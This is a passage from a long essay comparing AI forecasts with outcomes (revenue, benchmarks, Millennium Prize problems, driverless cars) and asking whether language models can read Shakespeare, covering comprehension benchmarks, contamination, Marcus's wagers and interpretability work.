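| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Three times too high |

These forecasters had recent scores and a visible trend, and they had to predict only twelve months ahead. They were also unusually bullish, with half of them expecting human-level AI by 2030. But bullishness doesn't seem to explain their success, since those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did very slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference could easily be chance.

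The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still $11 billion below actual revenue.

Experts can miss badly even at this range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its early surveys, compared with about 12 minutes for the 2016 survey. Yet the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the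 survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so scores on later sets could be lower.

The panel came closer on METR's time horizons. In spring 2026 the institute's median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR had already measured one close to that by that May.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 81% or more and a quarter giving 30% or less.

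Forecasters who gave low numbers often argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, which existing kinds of AI couldn't supply. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Those who gave high numbers pointed out that mathematics has clear rules and that machines can check proofs.

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. TechSpot reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis in 2012 as an example of a problem unlikely to be solved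 soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day, and it passed.

As mathematics, this would seem to settle the question. The panel's question has stricter terms, which the superforecaster Dan Mayland goes through in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*:

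| What the question requires | The Riemann proof in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publication in an outlet that the Clay Institute accepts | Computer code, with no conventional paper |
| Two years since publication | November 2028 at the earliest, even if the code counted |
| General acceptance among mathematicians | Computers have checked it, but people don't yet understand it |
| Five specialists would agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it | Likely |

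The last row is likely but not certain. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to a promising one, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Specialists would have to decide whether he could have succeeded without Claude's help. He probably would not have written 17 million lines of Lean by himself, which should count in Claude's favor.

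The Clay Institute calls Anthropic's Riemann proof historic but says that computer checking alone doesn't meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand the argument, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no", even though AI helped solve two of the problems in 2026, because the two-year rule made a "yes" nearly impossible unless someone published a solution before the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and forecast 2%. An expert who forecast 90%, convinced that AI would solve a problem within a year, would have been right about the mathematics but received a Brier score of 0.81.

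Whether the answer is "yes" by 2030 depends on how quickly somebody writes a readable paper and the institute acts on it. The institute announced its only award so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after publication. A "yes" by 2040 now looks very likely. In that case, an expert who said 81% would score 0.04, the median expert would score 0.16, and an expert who said 30% would score 0.49.

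Other versions of the question will resolve differently. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which excludes a proof that Alpöge guided but might include OpenAI's. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. A broader Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), had a forecast probability of 38% in November 2025.

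### Forecasts by people who can affect the result

Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved it in September 2026, only two months after the longer period ended. Many panelists who gave low numbers had ignored Hassabis's statement or dismissed it as company promotion.

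OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

This counts as a weak hit because OpenAI chose the milestone, directed money and staff toward it, and then judged whether it had succeeded. Human interns' work ranges from tidying data to producing publishable results, so the company had plenty of room to decide what an automated intern should be able to do. OpenAI's announcement illustrates why Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

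The targets are still informative, because OpenAI can see models that outsiders can't. If OpenAI admitted in March 2028 that it had missed the second target, that would be more convincing than another announcement of success, because the admission would go against its own interest. It could make a success equally convincing by publishing a list of research tasks now and letting outsiders grade the results.

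### Dates that were too early

Company forecasts about driverless cars have been much less accurate. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020. At the end of 2024, driverless cars from all companies provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States.

The expert panel may now be repeating the mistake on a smaller scale. Its median forecast for 2027 is 7.3% of trips, which would require the share to triple every year for three years. Based on the growth of Waymo, the largest operator, Mayland assumed the share would double each year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He thinks other forecasters see AI improving quickly and forget that companies have to build the cars and deal with each city's regulators.

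The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, partly in response to promises like Musk's, and has scored them every New Year's Day since. Many take the form "no earlier than", so they can fail only if the event happens before the date he gave. He was right that driverless cars would spread far more slowly than their makers promised, but he may have been too pessimistic. He expected no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pickup points in a major American city before 2032, even in a restricted area, but by 2024 Waymo was offering something very close to that in San Francisco. Whether this counts as a miss depends partly on how much help the cars are allowed to get from remote staff.

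Forecasters who grade their own predictions can also be too generous. Brooks predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he later gave himself credit because large language models took off in 2023. They were the next big thing, but they are a form of deep learning.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known recent forecast that could turn out too early. In it, AI takes over the research at a leading company during 2027 and far surpasses human ability by the end of the year. Almost all the important events in the scenario are still ahead. At one point in 2025, Lifland's median for human-level AI was around 2031, so the scenario described faster progress than he thought most likely. His group's latest update moved back toward the scenario, with a date of 2027 for automated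 research.

People who expect human-level AI soon and people who expect it later forecast the 2025 benchmark results about equally well, so those results don't show whether the scenario is on course. Lifland and the more skeptical Ege Erdil, for example, disagree less about future scores than about what high scores would mean for the rest of the world.

### Tests, real work and robots

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, with the largest errors in mathematics. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before they could solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones. Asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. Panelists who gave the Millennium question a high probability had a better argument. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make a huge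 number of attempts and learn which ones succeed, whereas the wiring of a house can't be checked as quickly or easily.

Forecast errors are smaller when a benchmark already has a trend and the deadline is a year away, but they still occur, as they did with the programming benchmark. There is little evidence that expertise or a strong forecasting record helps much.

AI's progress on real work is harder to judge because forecasters have made few checkable predictions about it. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the pessimists do. The revenue figures are evidence against the claim about usefulness, since even a very optimistic group guessed little more than half the true total. But a good deal of that revenue may come from customers who are experimenting, so it doesn't measure how much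 work the models do well.

The clearest cases of forecasts that were too early come from robotics, although there are only a few, and Brooks's dates were probably too late. Mayland invokes Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while tasks people do with barely a thought, such as picking things up, are often hard for them. That would explain why the 2016 respondents expected machines to handle laundry before essays. It can't explain all of the delay in driverless taxis, because even cars that drive well enough can't be deployed without factories and permits.

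More evidence on physical work will come soon, because the 2016 survey gave machines an even chance of being able to replace truck drivers by 2027 and shop assistants by 2031.

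## Whether today's models can read Shakespeare

Benzon expected Prospero by about 1996, and none of the later surveys asked when a machine could read a play. Language models now handle text well enough that someone might try to date the arrival of a system like Prospero. Any answer depends on what counts as reading, because Hays and Benzon wanted several things from Prospero.

Reading Shakespeare could mean passing one of three tests. The least demanding is the comprehension test, in which a program must answer questions about a play, including questions about things the play never says. In the interpretation test, the program must offer readings of the play that scholars find interesting. In the inspection test, which comes from Prospero's original purpose, people must be able to watch the program read and learn something from what they see.

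### A messenger and a raven

In the first act of *Macbeth*, Lady Macbeth has just learned from her husband's letter that witches have promised him the crown. A messenger tells her, "The King comes here tonight." She answers, "Thou'rt mad to say it!" and says her husband would have sent word so she could prepare. The messenger explains that the servant who brought word was so out of breath he could hardly speak. Once alone, she says that "the raven himself is hoarse" that croaks the king's arrival.

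To test comprehension, someone might ask why Lady Macbeth calls the messenger mad and why she then talks about preparations. She calls him mad because she has been thinking about how to make her husband king, and she has just heard that Duncan, the king he would have to replace, will spend the night in her house. She probably mentions preparations to give the messenger a harmless explanation for her outburst. The scene states neither answer, but most audiences work out both.

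Some readers think the raven in Lady Macbeth's line is the breathless servant, whom she describes as a bird of ill omen. Others think she means a real raven, which croaks even more hoarsely than usual because the news is so deadly. Editors have been explaining the line for centuries, so a program that repeated either reading would tell a scholar nothing new. To be useful, it would have to identify something in the play that the scholar had missed and explain why it matters.

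For the inspection test, people would look at what happened inside the program between the servant and the raven. They might find that it had connected "hoarse" with a man short of breath a few lines earlier, or that it had relied on an editor's note from its training text. Winston's Genesis displayed links of this kind, but only for a 37-sentence summary of the play.

### The lost wallet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the early Winograd schemas, thought in 2019 that machines were nowhere near passing a comprehension test. *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (Marcus and Davis, 2019) used a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy* in which a boy named Almanzo finds a wallet and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps his pocket and shouts that he has.

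Marcus and Davis wanted a machine to answer whether Thompson knew about the loss before the boy spoke, and why he slapped his pocket. Answering requires knowing that people can drop things without noticing and can check a pocket by feeling it from outside. They wrote that "no AI yet devised could reliably handle queries like these".

They had good evidence at the time. In November 2018 they tried four easier questions about the scene on a leading model, and it got two right. One of its wrong answers was that Thompson had found the wallet. They also tried Talk to Books, a Google program that searched 100,000 books for sentences close in meaning to a question. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty answers named Judas. Changing "pieces of silver" to "coins" reduced that to two, and changing "betrayed" to "sold out" as well reduced it to none.

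Marcus and Davis thought machine reading was possible but "a fairly distant prospect", and like the 1976 article, they gave no number of years. But a current chatbot will answer their questions about the wallet and will recognize Judas however someone phrases the question. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the wallet questions and an explanation of the first one have been in print since 2019.

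### Questions about whole books

Researchers have since written much harder tests. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses 479 works of fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. The books average 23 chapters and 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), several times the length of *Macbeth*. A model reads a whole book, then judges claims about it and explains each decision.

The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, that differ in a small detail. A pair about *Macbeth* might differ on whether Lady Macbeth first hears of the king's visit from a messenger or from her husband. The model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly.

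*SagaScale* (2026) builds its test from encyclopedia articles about full-length novels. It first removes any part of an article that contains criticism or subjective interpretation. A language model then turns parts of the remaining text into questions and checks the answers by searching online. The model being tested has only the book. Removing interpretation makes the answers easier to mark, but it also restricts the test to comprehension, so a question about why Lady Macbeth mentions a raven would probably be excluded.

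Even questions about plot can have faulty answer keys. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests whether models can spot plot holes. Its key treats some published stories as having none, but models sometimes reported plot holes in them. When people checked these apparent false alarms, a majority agreed with the model in 23% of cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were wrong in the rest. The key would have counted the correct reports as errors, so the researchers removed those cases before calculating the final scores.

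Whether a model passes also depends on how many mistakes it is allowed. Suppose a model answers 98% of questions about new novels correctly and a panel asks it 50. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting all 50 right. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 8%. Most people would say that someone who got 49 out of 50 had read the book, but a judge who required perfect reliability might not.

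### Why Shakespeare is a bad choice

*Macbeth* would make a poor comprehension test for a language model. The play has been on the web since the web began, along with summaries, study guides, lecture notes and much criticism. A student could write a decent essay from that secondary material without opening the play. Researchers call it contamination when the training data already contain a test's questions or answers.

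Underwood's *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?* describes one way to measure how well a model remembers books. Researchers at Berkeley hid characters' names in passages from novels and asked models to fill them in. A reader who had never seen the book would usually have to guess. GPT-4 did well enough to show it remembered many books in detail, while GPT-3.5 remembered less. Companies don't publish lists of the books they train on, so outsiders have to rely on tests like this one. Marcus argued in 2023 that we can conclude almost nothing about what a machine understands without knowing what is in its training data.

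Remembering a book doesn't always help a model. Underwood asked GPT-3.5 to predict what would happen next in 25 novels, and its predictions were no better for the books it remembered best, though he warns that 25 books can't settle the matter. *CLIPPER* also reports that earlier exposure to its books made no difference to how well its starting models performed.

These results may not carry over to Shakespeare. A model that remembers an obscure novel has seen the text, but probably nobody has written about the small detail in a *CLIPPER* claim. Thousands of people have written answers to nearly any question an examiner would think of about *Macbeth*. Contamination is therefore likely to be much worse for the most famous plays than for the average book on Project Gutenberg.

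The obvious remedy is to use fiction published after the model's training ended. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) used five novels from late 2024 and 2025, by writers such as Stephen King and Suzanne Collins. The researchers gave models the opening chapters, had them continue the story, and compared the results with the real next chapters. The choice of well-known authors weakens the protection a little. Collins's novel, for example, returns to the world of *The Hunger Games*, which any model's training data will cover well.

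*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) collects newly published fiction, news, code and other writing, and measures how well a model predicts it. The test has no questions or answer key to leak. The score is how far the model could compress the text, because better predictions make a smaller file. If the model gives the next token a probability p, storing that token takes log₂(1/p) bits. A token the model gives a 50% chance takes one bit, and a token it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten.

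A good compression score is only indirect evidence of comprehension. A model would need to follow the plot of a detective story to predict the murderer's name on the last page, but most of the words in a novel depend much more on grammar and style than on the plot.

New novels also lack much of what makes Shakespeare hard. Novelists today write in modern English for readers who share most of their beliefs, while a reader of Sonnet 129 has to know what Elizabethans thought about "spirit". An obscure play from Shakespeare's time would have the old language and little published criticism, but models may have seen the text. The cleanest test would be a new play in convincing Elizabethan English, kept secret until the models are tested on it, and someone would have to write it.

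### Marcus's wagers

Marcus has done more than most skeptics to make reading a testable milestone. In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected human-level AI by 2029. Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offering him a $100,000 bet and listing five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to read a novel and "reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc." Another was to watch a film and accurately say what was happening. The others were to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Musk would have won if AI could do at least three.

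Other people added money until Marcus's side of the bet reached $500,000, but a week later Musk had not replied. Marcus's list is therefore better understood as a set of dated forecasts than as a bet. In 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system would have to do all three things, which makes the bet harder for Musk's side to win.

Other forecasters think he will be wrong about novels. By December 2024, 402 people had answered Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, and their combined forecast was a 99% chance of "yes" by the end of 2029. They gave the same figure for films. The forecast will have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001 if the question resolves "yes", and a score of 0.98 if it resolves "no".

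Marcus did find someone to bet against at the end of 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out unusually careful terms:

| Term | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| Novels | Read new mainstream novels, without reviews, and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
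| Films | Follow the plot twists of an unseen film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions |
| Cost | Roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task |
| Number of systems | Some tailoring is fine, but not ten completely separate systems |
| Judges | A panel that both men accept, with broad discretion |
| Stakes | $20,000 from Brundage if he loses, $2,000 from Marcus if he does |

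The words "beyond the literal text" matter most for reading. Marcus and Brundage limit them to what "would be clear to ordinary people", so a question about a new novel's equivalent of Lady Macbeth's outburst would be fair, but one about its equivalent of the raven probably would not. The cost allowance also helps Brundage, because a system with $1 million of computing could read the same novel many times and check each answer before giving it.

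Brundage accepted ten-to-one odds, so he breaks even only if his chance of winning is 20/22, or about 91%, and he was presumably more confident than that. The 54 people who answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in January 2025. That 17% doesn't conflict with the 99% for novels. Three of the ten tasks call for Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, and AI must do at least one of those three for Brundage to win, so he could lose even if AI read every new novel perfectly.

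Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he had already listed things he doubted AI could do by then, including following a film it had never seen.

By Marcus's own count, both forecasts came true. In September 2026, he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He gave no separate verdict on novels, and his main complaint was that machines still make things up. No panel has ruled on any of the tasks.

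His count may now be too low for at least one of them. The mathematical task is to translate existing proofs into a form that computers can check, and a later clarification requires 20 successes out of 20. Williams reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Claude helped find in November 2026 is written entirely in this form. Writing such a proof is a different task, but a system that can do it can probably translate many published proofs. For novels, the dispute is mostly about the word "reliably", and the terms don't specify how many mistakes the judges should forgive.

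### Readings that would interest a scholar

No comparable wager exists for interpretation, partly because people have not agreed on what makes a good answer. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes that literary scholars help write test questions, such as why a passage is ironic. Several people would write sample answers to show different ways of responding. If a model gave an answer unlike any of the samples, graders would have to judge it against the text instead of marking it wrong.

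The proposal also covers passages that look different after a later scene. When the messenger arrives, Lady Macbeth seems ready to kill the king herself. In the next act she says she would have done it if he hadn't looked like her father as he slept. A good interpretation of the earlier scene has to fit the later one too, and a grader can check that without having a single correct answer in mind.

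*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests both linguistic and literary analysis, but at least part of it concerns language more than literature. In one run of 15 questions, all 15 are labeled "philology", the study of historical texts and their language, and only two are also labeled "literary analysis". If the rest of the benchmark is similar, a model could score well without being good at literary analysis.

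A critic also has to notice which phrases deserve attention. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested whether models could find the expressions that three readers had marked as original in each passage. GPT-5 was among the best after seeing a few examples. Smaller models trained for the task did worse than large reasoning models, and the researchers concluded that the task was very difficult. Some of the difficulty may come from treating three readers' choices as the correct answers, since a fourth reader might have marked other phrases.

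Models can also help with other people's interpretations. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can find evidence in a literary work for a scholar's claim about it. Finding evidence is scholarly work, and someone who had the idea about the breathless servant might want a program that found every other messenger in Shakespeare. But the scholar has already supplied the idea, and the researchers regard such a system as a complement to human scholarship.

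Scholars who have been asked for their opinions are divided. For *Story Ribbons* (2025), researchers interviewed two professors and a doctoral student before building a tool that uses language models to draw the storylines of books. One hoped that the models' analyses would help people "see literature under a new interpretation". Another said that many colleagues were wary and feared being replaced. Because the interviews took place before the tool existed, they can't show whether it helped anyone find a new interpretation.

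Rovira (2025), in *on computational literary criticism & a conversation with Claude 3.7*, argues that a language model can't replace close reading and would probably flatten a text's meaning. He also doubts that models can handle words with several senses unless someone codes each sense separately. He is mistaken on this last point, because a model represents each occurrence of a word differently depending on the words around it, so nobody has to list the senses in advance.

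Rovira makes a stronger point when he asks about words that carry several meanings at once, such as "spirit" in Sonnet 129. A model can easily list the meanings, but an interesting critic would explain what the poem gains from having all of them.

### Watching a model read

Benzon replied to Rovira the next day that he wasn't recommending language models as a tool for analyzing texts. Benzon (2025) regards them as "something of an 'existence proof'" that linguistic form is computational, which would mean that critics can use ideas about computation to describe how a text is put together. He also wrote that the models show "sophisticated capabilities" and that literary studies can't avoid them.

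Benzon is less happy with how people build today's models. *Hallucinations* (Mair 2023) reproduces a note in which he called the machines "marvelous and fascinating" but complained that their makers seemed to know and care little about language itself. Prospero's builders, by contrast, would have had to work out what a poet knows and then write it down.

Benzon's disappointment is probably clearest in a late 2024 comment on one of Marcus's posts. The comment is almost certainly his, because the writer says he was Hays's student and worked on a Shakespeare sonnet in the mid-1970s. He recalls imagining that people would one day be able to give a computer a text and then "look under the hood" to see how it read. He grants that current models can read literature "in some non-trivial sense of the term", but sees no reason to think they do it as people do. He argues that much of human emotion comes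 from parts of the brain below the cortex, and that language models are "all cortex".

Benzon's signed writing supports both parts of this claim. He accepts that the models are capable, and he had valued Prospero mainly for what its builders could see. But a language model doesn't have to read like a person to pass the inspection test. Scholars could learn something from an unfamiliar way of reading if they could follow it.

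In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models finished a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the model had activated internal patterns that stood for possible rhymes, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. This is a small part of what Hays and Benzon wanted in 1976, since it shows a program choosing a rhyme and then writing a line that ends with it.

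The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short, while a play has thousands of lines that depend on one another. People can also ask a model how it arrived at a reading, but its explanation may not describe what happened inside it.

Underwood's experiment suggests another way to learn from a model's reading without examining its internals. He moved through each novel about 900 words at a time, much as Benzon's virtual reading would have moved a window through a play. At each step, the model summarized the new passage and predicted what would happen next. Underwood then measured how far the prediction was from a summary of what did happen.

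Underwood tried the same thing himself with 51 passages from two novels he had never read. His predictions tended to go wrong where the model's did, but the correlation was modest (0.41) and came from a single reader. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, which was first serialized in a magazine, the model's predictions were worst at the ends of installments, where Conan Doyle had put his cliffhangers. Underwood admits that he picked this example because it worked and that some other serials he looked at didn't show the pattern. Still, a literary historian could use the method to study when cliffhangers became common, which is the sort of use Hays and Benzon had in mind.

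### Several dates for one program

The 1976 fantasy doesn't say which test Prospero had to pass. If the program had to read in what Benzon later called an interesting but not human way, the interpretation test seems closest. If it was supposed to simulate a human mind, even the inspection test is too easy, because people might look inside a model and find nothing like a human mind.

| What Prospero has to do | Date of arrival | Verdict on Benzon's 1996 |
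|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a famous play | Probably by 2023, with a lot of help from memory | About 27 years too early |
| Reliably answer questions about new fiction | Plausibly already, but no panel has ruled | About 30 years too early, or more |
| Offer readings that interest scholars | None until scholars agree on a standard | Too early, by an unknown amount |
| Let people follow how it reads a play | Not yet | At least 30 years too early |

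The 2023 date is a judgment rather than a test result. Underwood wrote that year that "models can read", and GPT-4 had come out that spring. If the model had to work from the text alone, without remembering any criticism, the date would be later and might be impossible to establish for *Macbeth*.

Scholars could set a datable milestone for the interpretation test by having a panel read essays about a new play without knowing which ones a machine had written. The milestone would be reached when the panel judged the machine's essays worth publishing as often as those of professional critics. The date would still depend on who sat on the panel, since a group that included both Rovira and the professor who hoped for new interpretations might take a long time to agree.

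Benzon would have expected people to be able to follow how a program reads long before it understood a whole play. The builders of a hand-written Prospero would have put in every concept and rule themselves, so they could have followed its reading from the first day, as was the case with Genesis. Language models learned to answer the questions first, and people are still trying to find out how they do it.
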